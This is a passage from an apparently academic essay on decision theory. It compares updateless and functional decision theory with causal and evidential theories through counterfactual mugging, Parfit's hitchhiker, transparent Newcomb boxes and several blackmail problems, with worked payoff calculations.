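Two policies tie for first place, but now a tie-break does no harm, since both copies make the same comparison and settle on the same policy. Only then does each copy look up the letter for its own number. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

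EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × u(E)

and on receiving X it returns f(X).

UDT 1.0's formula allows the good outcome in this example but doesn't guarantee it. The copies coordinate if M, the mathematical intuition, happens to make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will pick B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will pick A. But whoever built M would have had to solve the coordination problem first and put the answer in.

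The same problem can also arise without ties. Suppose the copies win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each expects the other to press button 1, neither can do better alone than by pressing button 1 too. They then win $100 each instead of $200, even though they want the same outcome. An agent who compares whole policies chooses button 2 for both.

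The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the number of policies an agent must compare. If she must choose between two acts before each of ten yes-or-no observations, she could face 1,023 different situations, depending on what she has observed so far, and there are 2 to the power of 1,023 policies. Nobody could compare them one by one. So UDT 1.1 is best understood as a standard for which policy is right, and any real agent would need an easier way to find that policy.

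### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do in situations that never arise. Omega tells an agent that he tossed a fair coin, having decided to ask her for $100 if it landed tails, which it did. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if she was someone who would pay the $100 on tails. She will never see Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

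| | Tails | Heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Agent who would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The upper figure is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000. Under UDT, she hands over the money because paying on tails is part of the better policy, and UDT does not compare the policies again after she learns that the coin landed tails.

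Dai works through the same case as a short program, with heads and tails swapped and $100 in the agent's account at the start. An agent that pays ends with an average of $5,050 over the two results, and one that refuses always ends with $100, so the difference is again $4,950. Dai's Omega need not be a perfect predictor. With these sums, paying gives the higher average balance if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

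An agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay. Her payment cannot cause the coin to have landed differently, and it gives her no evidence that the coin did, because she already knows the result. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the forum where Dai and Nesov published their posts, calls both theories dynamically inconsistent here, since an agent who follows either would see the value of agreeing if someone asked her beforehand.

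If inconsistency means making a plan and then abandoning it, an agent can avoid it by foreseeing that she will refuse and never planning to pay. But she would still accept a binding contract if offered one before the toss. Nesov describes a contract under which she must pay a third party $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. He then rules it out by having her learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

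### The agent who has seen tails

She can object that the $4,950 is an average over two outcomes, and she already knows which one she got. Nesov himself says that paying seems absurd from her position, since the coin has landed and she will never get the $10,000. The hitchhiker who pays is at least alive, and the one-boxer usually gets a million dollars, but the agent who pays here gets nothing in return. She also can't count on another version of herself having the money, because Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and that, even if physics gives rise to many branching worlds, it lands the same way in almost all of them.

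A reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying feel natural with an example. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel they owe it to him. Other readers replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again, and that he might have handed over the prize even to someone who would not have repaid him. These differences give even a CDT agent reasons to pay Bob that she lacks with Omega.

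Changing the setting raises a similar difficulty. LessWrong's article on the problem reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of the environment and often made such offers. But if the agent can expect further offers, paying may bring her future gains, so CDT can recommend it too. The intuition supports UDT only if people still have it when told that the agent will meet Omega only once.

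A symmetrical version of the case gives the objector a better reason to reconsider. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one who always refuses gets nothing. The payer ends up richer in the actual world however the coin lands, so her advantage no longer depends on averaging over a world that did not happen. The objector can still reply that on heads the $10,000 depends only on what the payer would have done on tails, so she would have had $10,000 instead of $9,900 if she had kept the $100. This is the two-boxer's reply in Newcomb's problem, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses here.

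The symmetrical case supports choosing by policy, but it doesn't quite answer the agent in Nesov's original case, who is worse off for paying. Under UDT, her only reason to pay is that she should care about how things go across all the worlds her prior allowed. Dai's formalism builds in this concern, since the agent has preferences over a whole list of programs and none is singled out as the actual one. Someone who cares only about the world she is in will not see that as a reason. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the matter as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory that leads to the same recommendations. This makes the payment easier to understand, but it requires conceding that a person who feels no loyalty to her past self makes no mistake in calculation if she refuses.

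### Two questions that UDT answers together

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which UDT differs from CDT. The first is whether the agent treats her choice as evidence, as a physical cause, or as the output of a function that other systems share. The second is whether she conditions on her observations before choosing.

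Their graphs give each ordinary variable a companion node that fixes how the variable responds to its inputs. For a decision, the companion is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to her policy. An updateful theory compares decisions, conditioning on what the agent has seen, while an updateless theory compares decision rules without that conditioning. Both changes are necessary. An agent who compared rules but still conditioned on her observations would still treat what she sees as settled, and would generally choose as before.

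Combining three kinds of dependence with two attitudes to observation gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues apply them to Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor puts a million in the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. If he merely predicted whether she would take one box, she could make him wrong every time by taking one box when the second was empty and both when it was full. Predicting her response to a full box avoids this problem, because what she would do on seeing a full box doesn't depend on whether he fills it.

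| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the answer depends on whether the agent updates. Under all three updateful theories she takes both boxes, since she can see what they contain. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she will usually see an empty box, and her expected winnings are $11,000. An agent whose policy is to take one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that almost all the one-boxers end up with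 a million, but calls two-boxing the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more.

Updating makes no difference in the twin case, since neither twin observes anything before choosing. The kind of dependence a theory considers does matter. Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent's decision rule causes the prediction, but it defects against her twin because her rule doesn't cause the twin's rule. Both rules come from the same source code, so they have a common cause, and a physical change to how the code runs in one machine would leave the other machine unchanged. FDT instead supposes a change in how that code behaves wherever it runs, so the twin's choice changes too.

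The causal case for one-boxing under updateless CDT depends on when the agent forms her policy. If she first thinks of it in front of the boxes, it cannot have causally influenced the predictor. She one-boxes only because the theory evaluates her policy as though she were fixing it before the predictor examined her. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the calculation, just as she agreed that an early enough contract to one-box is worth signing, and still take both boxes.

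### Is FDT a version of UDT?

FDT is updateless in this classification, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as updatelessness combined with a logical notion of cause. They add that FDT as originally published selects an act for the current observation rather than a whole decision rule, but that this is not the same as updating. UDT 1.0 also selects an act, whereas UDT 1.1 selects a whole rule. The formula for FDT given earlier intervenes on what the procedure returns on one input, as UDT 1.0 does. The policy-choosing version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer is close to UDT 1.1.

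The remaining difference is in how the theories determine what depends on a decision. FDT uses interventions on a graph, while Dai's procedure uses its mathematical intuition to judge what would happen if S returned Y. MacDermott and colleagues report that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to class it with FDT because the two theories seem to involve the same dependencies. They admit that comparing the theories is hard, since nobody has fully defined either one.

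They also recommend updateless EDT as an alternative to both. It needs only ordinary probabilities that relate decision rules to outcomes, so it avoids the question of where to draw FDT's logical arrows. As far as they can tell, it disagrees with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT is attractive for a reader who is persuaded that agents should choose policies but doubts counterpossibles, though it gives up FDT's explanation of why a predictor differs from a lesion.

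### Which prior?

LessWrong defines the best policy as the one that is best by the agent's prior beliefs. It is clear which beliefs those are in the urn problem, but less clear in counterfactual mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the figure of 0.5 comes from. By the time the agent hears of the game, the coin has landed and Omega has told her the result, so she never knew the rules while still uncertain about the toss.

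At least three sets of beliefs might serve as her prior. Paying is worth −$100 if her prior includes the result, and $4,950 if it includes the rules but not the result. She could also use the beliefs she had before she heard of Omega, but then she must consider other strange beings she might have met instead.

A reader of Nesov's post invented a being called No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000, so refusing is better if p is more than about 33%. An updateless agent still counts the No-mega worlds after Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. Discarding them would be updating, and the same reasoning would let the agent discard the world where the coin landed heads.

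A better reply is that before either of them appeared, she had no more reason to expect a being who rewards refusers than one who rewards payers. These possibilities roughly cancel, so her decision depends on Omega's offer. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about the prior that no later observation can correct. An agent who really did expect No-megas at the start should refuse, and UDT provides no standard for judging her wrong.

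The choice is harder when it depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Omega could decide by whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of 50%, which makes agreeing to pay worth $4,950, as before. But one of the answers is impossible, and a prior that took account of every mathematical truth would give it a probability of zero. An agent with that prior would refuse to pay if the digit came out against her. To be updateless about logic as well as coins, she must retain a state of mathematical ignorance and choose from it even after calculating the digit. This raises the question of how much ignorance to retain, because if she goes back far enough, she knows too little arithmetic to evaluate any policy.

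### The price of a poor prior

The most serious practical objection to UDT is that it binds the agent to judgements she made when she knew least. Its defenders reply that an updateless agent still uses information, since learning just means responding to news as her earlier self would have wanted. They can add that information never harms her, whereas it can harm a CDT or EDT agent. If such an agent could bind herself before Omega's toss, she would do so and expect to gain $4,950, but if she hears the result first, she refuses and gets nothing.

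How well this reply works depends on the agent's prior. Suppose that Omega's coin might be biased and that the agent can look up its record. With Nesov's sums, a policy of paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of heads is above about 1%. If her prior allowed for biased coins, her best policy is to pay on tails unless the record shows that heads almost never comes up. She learns the bias from the record but still disregards the result of the toss. If her prior left out biased coins, her policy has no such exception, and she will pay even when the record shows a thousand tails in a row. An updating agent with the same blind spot could revise her view of the coin once she noticed it, but a strictly updateless agent keeps judging policies by her original prior, which gives biased coins no probability.

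Shared experience may not bring updateless agents into agreement. People who update on the same plentiful evidence often end up with similar beliefs, even if they started with somewhat different ones. But two updateless agents who agree about everything that has happened may still follow different policies, because each gives weight to worlds that the evidence has ruled out, and they started with different weights. If they then bargain with each other, each may be following a plan suited to the opponents she originally expected rather than the one she faces.

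Could the agent learn everything first and decide afterwards which facts to act on? This seems to offer the advantages of both approaches, but the problem returns one level up. If her decision about which facts to use depends on what she has learned, others can predict that dependence and exploit it. If it does not, she settled it in advance and is simply updateless. She has to trade the benefit of responding to a fact against the disadvantage of being known to respond to it, and she must make this trade before she knows what the fact is. (When both parties reason in this way, each may hurry to commit before learning about the other.)

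One natural proposal for a partly updateless theory is to update on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations of the world. Thinking harder would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by her own judgment. She would still pay Omega when he tosses a coin, but she would refuse in the version with the digit of π. Supporters can accept that loss, arguing that such cases are probably rare and that an agent who saw one coming could still bind herself. However, she would have to decide whether to bind herself before thinking much about it, which is the predicament the proposal was meant to remove. The proposal also does not protect her from opponents who commit themselves before doing their own calculations.

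Another compromise is for the agent to follow her prior until she becomes aware of a possibility it omitted, then reconsider as if she had known of it from the start. This would solve her problem in the case of the thousand tails. It would not settle disputes between agents who had thought of the same possibilities but weighted them differently. She would also need to ask whether a rival could benefit by telling her about a new possibility at a convenient moment.

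UDT selects the policy that is best by the agent's prior, so none of this shows an error within the theory. The critic objects to judging policies by that prior. He doubts that a choice is rational just because an earlier, less informed self would have approved it, and his doubt grows as the agent learns more.

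## Why pay the driver after the rescue?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a fairly easy case for judging a policy by earlier beliefs, because the agent's beliefs in the desert were accurate. She knew the terms of the offer and how well the driver detects lies, and she learns nothing in the city that contradicts this.

If she would pay in the city, the driver recognises this 99 times in 100 and takes her there, and she loses $1,000. The other time he misjudges her and leaves her to die, which costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she would keep the money, he leaves her 99 times in 100 and gives her a free ride once. Her expected losses are therefore

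Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

About nine tenths of the payer's expected loss comes from the driver's rare mistakes, not from the payment.

He could be a far worse judge of character and paying would still be the better policy. Let q be the probability that he reads her correctly, whichever policy she has. The two policies are equally good when

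q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000

which gives q = 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 whether or not box B is full, whereas the hitchhiker pays only if she survives.

This threshold assumes that the driver errs equally often about payers and non-payers. Without that assumption, his overall accuracy says little about which policy is better. Suppose 99 hitchhikers in 100 would pay. A soft-hearted driver who takes everybody is right about 99% of them, yet nobody gains by being a payer. A suspicious driver who takes one payer in 100 and no one else is wrong about 98% of them, yet paying is the better policy because only payers have any chance of rescue. If a driver takes payers with probability r and non-payers with probability s, paying is the better policy when

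(r − s) × $1,000,000 > r × $1,000

The left side is the value of the payer's extra chance of rescue, and the right side is her expected payment.

### What changes on arrival

EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but doesn't recommend paying the driver, because the agent in the city already knows that she was rescued. MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to show why this knowledge matters. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is evidence about her decision rule, which is evidence about the prediction, which determines what is in the box. If she can see the prediction's result, conditioning on it blocks that path, and arriving in the city has the same effect.

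An FDT agent doesn't condition on her arrival, so in the city she still compares $10,990 with $990,000, and she pays. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a deterministic procedure returns the same output for the same input wherever and whenever it runs. So the driver's question in the desert about what she would do in the city concerns the same output as her own question in the city about what to do.

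### The same choice with transparent boxes

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people think she should take both boxes. They claim that leaving the $1,000 in the other box is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver.

The payoffs bear this out. Here "gives up $1,000" means paying the driver or leaving box A behind.

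| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The other party expects her to give up $1,000, and she does | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The other party expects her to give up $1,000, and she doesn't | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The other party doesn't expect her to give up $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it, and adding the same sum to every outcome cannot change which policy is better. The one remaining difference is in the bottom row, where a hitchhiker left behind has no further choice to make, but an agent who sees that box B is empty can still take or leave the $1,000 in box A. The table gives the payoff for an agent who takes it.

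Suppose an agent using FDT sees a full box. She intervenes on what her procedure returns for that observation. Its output for seeing an empty box is separate, so let e be the probability that she would take both boxes in that case.

She first sets the output for a full box to "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and she takes the million. With probability 0.01 he gets her wrong and leaves the box empty, so her other output determines what she does. Then she sets the output for a full box to "both boxes". Now the predictor fills box B only if he makes a mistake. The expected values are

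One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × e × $1,000 = $990,000 + e × $10

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × e × $1,000 = $10,010 + e × $990

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) If she would certainly take both boxes when she sees that one is empty, e is 1 and the totals are the $990,010 and $11,000 given earlier. She should take both in that case, since the predictor doesn't respond to that choice and she would otherwise leave with nothing. Whatever e is, one-boxing when she sees a full box is far better.

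An agent following functional decision theory can see a million dollars in box B, yet when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines that box B is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if her decision procedure told her to take both boxes when B is full, she would probably never have faced a full box. They admit that the extra $1,000 tempts them somewhat, but reply that an agent who would take it finds box B empty 99 times in 100. A two-boxer can accept that statistic and still object that this agent can see that her box is full.

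### Gratitude and promises

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, even though the payoffs are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on the money in the box in Newcomb's problem, but on dying in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. They also suggest that paying the driver seems like a moral matter, since keeping the money means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

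This treats the moral explanation too quickly. If the hitchhiker cares more about keeping her word than about $1,000, she is better off paying, so CDT and EDT also recommend that she pay. Her preference changes the problem and isn't a framing effect. In the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, dollars stand for utility, and the $1,000 loss already accounts for her gratitude and guilt. Readers who feel certain that she should pay may not have set those feelings aside, so their certainty is weak evidence for FDT.

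Changing the story suggests that much of the intuition for paying the driver is moral. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes a version by Yudkowsky in which the driver and the hitchhiker are both perfectly selfish. A driver who stops only for money has less claim to gratitude, but the hitchhiker still owes him what she promised. Suppose instead that he asks for nothing, studies her face, and takes her to the city if and only if he expects her to burn $1,000 when she gets there. She has promised nothing, and burning the money benefits nobody. Her payoffs are unchanged, so FDT still recommends burning it, but this no longer seems like common sense. It seems about as strange as leaving $1,000 in a transparent box.

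FDT also differs from promise-keeping. A person of her word pays even a soft-hearted driver who would have taken her anyway, but an FDT agent who knows what he is like keeps the money, because nothing he did depended on what she would do. With the 99% accurate driver, FDT recommends paying any agreed price up to about $989,900, at which paying and refusing are equally good policies. That is probably much more than she would pay out of gratitude.

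### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares offer other reasons to give up the $1,000, which don't rely on intuitions about the stories. One starts from the common view in economics that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, because she can always do what she would have done without it.

EDT conflicts with this principle when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent can wear a blindfold, and the predictor foresees this and predicts what she will do while wearing it. An EDT agent who wears the blindfold faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent takes the million in both situations and values being able to see at $10, because it lets her take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when box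 B is empty.

This is an embarrassing result for EDT, but it does little damage to CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold and expects $11,000 either way, so she has no reason to buy one. She can even use the argument herself, since paying to avoid bad news is just what causal decision theorists accuse EDT agents of doing. (Information can still harm her in counterfactual mugging.)

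Information is harmless to an FDT agent only when other people respond to what she would do with it, not to the fact that she has it. If the driver refused to carry anyone who knew his name, for example, knowing it would leave any hitchhiker worse off, whatever decision theory she followed.

### Acting as if bound

CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to pay the driver, or to leave the $1,000 in its transparent box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this precommitment that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had.

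MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent can do this even if the problem takes her by surprise. She realises that she would have liked to commit herself, acts as if she had, and does just as well. But this requires the predictor to forecast her actions as reliably as those of someone who had signed a contract. A driver who can read a contract may trust it more than his reading of her face, so an FDT hitchhiker could still have reason to sign one.

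As in Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist approves of signing a contract early enough to have an effect, which here means in the desert. Once the hitchhiker has signed, refusing to pay in the city might bring a lawsuit that costs more than $1,000, so CDT recommends paying. Without a contract, paying neither causes the rescue nor prevents a lawsuit. Her reason for binding herself was to get rescued, and acting as if she were bound after the rescue doesn't bring it about. Similarly, someone who had a good reason to be vaccinated before an epidemic no longer has that reason after it has passed.

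A defender of FDT will object that the rescue depended on a forecast of the payment, whereas catching the disease did not depend on a forecast of your later vaccination. The difference is real, but the causal decision theorist denies that it gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay now. The hitchhiker knows exactly what each act will bring her, so she should take the better result, under the principle that William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that it can sometimes be better to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that the precommitment and information arguments get their force from the further claim that FDT agents get more of what they want.

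Viger, Hoefer and Viger try to connect the plan to the act without relying on FDT. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has left the club. On their view, a rational person's intentions are coherent over time, and this coherence links her choice in Newcomb's problem to the predictor's forecast. The idea has some appeal in the hitchhiker case, because the hitchhiker expected to reach the city safely, so her arrival gives her no reason that she had not already considered when she decided to pay. It is less helpful for an agent who meets the transparent boxes without warning, since she has no earlier decision to follow through on.

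### What Parfit concluded

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used the case to show that the self-interest theory can be, in his phrase, indirectly self-defeating, not to show that the hitchhiker should pay. On this theory, it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself, yet the stranded man does badly because he never acts against his own interests. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory recommends that the man make himself trustworthy if he can.

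To become trustworthy, the hitchhiker might have to believe that keeping a costly promise is rational. Parfit argues that the self-interest theory's advice to acquire this belief can't show that the belief is true. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the theory implies that keeping such a promise is irrational. If the theory is false, its advice doesn't support the belief.

The same reply works against part of the precommitment argument. That argument starts from the commitments CDT and EDT agents would sign, so it shows at most that they have reason to become a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, but Parfit thinks we can only hope for this, since the best theory of rationality might recommend that we believe another one. An FDT agent does not need the precommitment argument, because she pays on the grounds that the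 driver's forecast depended on the output of her decision procedure.

Parfit also has a counterexample, which is harder for her to set aside. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy it and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. To escape, the captive makes himself someone who always ignores threats and believes it is rational to do so. Threatening him is now pointless, so he is almost certainly free. But the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the captive hands over a coconut. The captive refuses, knowing what will follow, and both die.

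For Parfit, this is another case of rational irrationality, since the captive was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it. He allows that there may be other reasons to keep a promise that is against one's interests. But if the hitchhiker should pay because paying is part of the best policy, the same argument can apply to refusing in the coconut case. Refusing is also part of the captive's best policy if the bomber's lapses are rare enough and the captive can't safely make an exception for them.

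## Why refuse blackmail that has already been sent?

Parfit's captive refuses to hand over a coconut because he has turned himself into someone who ignores threats. An FDT agent has no general rule of ignoring threats, but she will refuse to give in to one she knows is genuine when a policy of refusing would probably have kept it from being sent.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised the standard example. A researcher has the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. Yudkowsky and Soares later used smaller sums and called the problem mechanical blackmail. In their version, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information incriminating both him and the agent, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program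 is running, it will stop only if the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program if and only if he expects the agent to pay. She learns from a letter that it is running.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts her choice or punishes her. Punishing her is usually against his interests, so she may doubt that he will do it. Most threats have this weakness, but the mechanical blackmailer's program leaves it no such choice, so the agent cannot hope that it is bluffing.

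### What the agent imagines when she imagines refusing

A CDT agent pays because the program is already running, so her choice is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because she has learned from the letter that the program is running, and refusing would only be evidence of a larger loss. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so he can safely threaten either agent. Both agents would pay for the chance to bind themselves in advance to refuse.

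An FDT agent intervenes on what her procedure returns when she sees the letter. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he foresees this and never starts the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even though refusing would cost her $1,000,000 if the program were running.

Against a perfect predictor, this agent never receives a letter. She must still decide what she would do with one, because the blackmailer predicts her decision before choosing whether to threaten her. Soares and Fallenstein say that she acts as if she can't tell whether she is really seeing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

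Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects also leads to refusal here. It does not in a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. The researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. He knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will do so. The AI would do best to rewrite itself, since he would foresee this and not release the virus.

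Under causal reasoning, however, nothing the AI does now can affect what the researcher infers from code he already has. Suppose a CDT agent is sure the researcher will predict that it won't rewrite itself. It then expects the virus whatever it does, and would rather keep the option of paying $100 million than commit to losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent using FDT or UDT rewrites itself, because it treats its own decision and the researcher's forecast as results of the same computation.

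### How good does the predictor have to be?

If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, a policy of refusing is no longer free. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09%, with payers always receiving the threat. The expected losses are

Would pay: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

Would refuse: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

The FDT agent still refuses, even though the letter shows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose the million. Refusing and paying are equally good policies at an error rate of 0.1%, where the error rate times $1,000,000 equals $1,000.

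Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only 0.00011 × $1,000,000 = $110, so she should refuse. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100, so she should pay.

More generally, let r be the chance that she receives the threat if she would pay, and s the chance that she receives it if she would refuse. Refusing is the better policy when

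s × (harm threatened) < r × (sum demanded)

FDT therefore recommends refusing only if doing so makes a threat sufficiently less likely, given the size of the demand relative to the harm. With the sums in Soares and Fallenstein's version, and a loss of exactly $150 million, refusing is better if refusers face the virus less than two thirds as often as payers. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, refusers must face the threat less than a thousandth as often as payers.

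This is a much stricter condition than in Parfit's hitchhiker, where 50.03% accuracy from the driver was enough. The hitchhiker who pays gives up $1,000 to reduce her risk of losing $1,000,000, whereas the blackmail victim who refuses saves $1,000 and accepts some risk of losing $1,000,000.

A blackmailer has a reason to avoid refusers, since an unpaid threat costs him $1 million too. But he may still threaten them often enough that refusing isn't worthwhile. Suppose there are 1,000 possible victims, of whom 990 would pay and 10 would refuse. He recognises every payer but has a 5% chance of mistaking each refuser for a payer, and he threatens everyone he expects to pay. On average he collects $990,000 and loses $500,000, so he profits. A refuser's expected loss is $50,000 and a payer's is $1,000, so an agent whose decision has no bearing on the other victims' decisions should pay.

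The answer can change if many of the victims reason as she does, because the output of her decision procedure then affects how many refusers he faces. If 500 of the 1,000 refused, he would collect $500,000 and lose $25 million at the same error rate, so he would have to stop or learn to predict better.

### Paying for good news

A letter can also come from someone who has no power to cause the harm it describes. In the problem called XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which means one or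 the other but not both.)

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. But the table shows that her willingness to pay never saves her from termites and only costs her $1,000 when the house is sound. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% probability and would cost the agent $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. The expected loss is $100.2 million for an agent who would pay and $0.6 million for one who would refuse.

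CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they imagine paying differently. A CDT agent who has termites thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. That would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that if she were going to pay, the letter would not have come, though the termites would still be there. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts it, paying changes only when the letter arrives. (The calculation there adds $1,000 to the payer's loss even when she has termites, but an infallible predictor would not write to her in that case.)

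Among all the people the predictor might have written to, termites are equally common whether they would pay or refuse, and the refusers keep their $1,000. An EDT agent might defend paying because, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. But this comparison leaves out the payers who have termites, since they never get a letter.

Knowing herself better helps the EDT agent in the smoking lesion case, but it would not help her here. Even if she understands her motives perfectly and expects to pay, she still thinks that refusing would mean she has termites. She would do better to choose before the letter came, when her policy is no evidence about termites. She would then bind herself to refuse, and an updateless version of EDT would also recommend refusing. The case therefore counts against evidential reasoning that conditions on the letter, but not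 against updateless EDT.

David Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that XOR blackmail supports this charge, but they offer a case without an exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, with green for freedom and red for torture. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

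If John is an EDT agent, he pays when he sees red. If he never pays, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it, so his payment makes the warning less informative and less worrying. CDT and FDT agents in his place would keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their calculation depends on a disputed view of how someone should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. XOR blackmail avoids that dispute, though it requires a more unusual character.

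### Threats that come anyway

Some blackmailers choose victims without considering how they will respond, either by picking names at random or by threatening everyone they can find. Then r and s are equal, so an FDT agent who knows the blackmailer is of this kind pays whenever the demand is smaller than the threatened harm, just as a CDT or EDT agent would.

The agent often won't know which kind of blackmailer she faces. Suppose that some blackmailers are perfect predictors, others threaten everyone, and all of them send identical letters. A policy of refusing deters the predictors but costs her $1,000,000 whenever one of the others threatens her. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, she should refuse only if fewer than one in a thousand of the blackmailers she might meet would threaten her regardless of her policy.

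Suppose an agent refuses blackmail as a policy and a letter arrives anyway. She can infer that the sender threatens everyone, since a blackmailer who could predict her response would have left her alone. But if that inference would lead her to pay, she would pay whenever a letter arrived, and blackmailers who can predict her would foresee this and write to her too. She can safely make exceptions only for blackmailers she can recognise by a sign that the predictors can't imitate.

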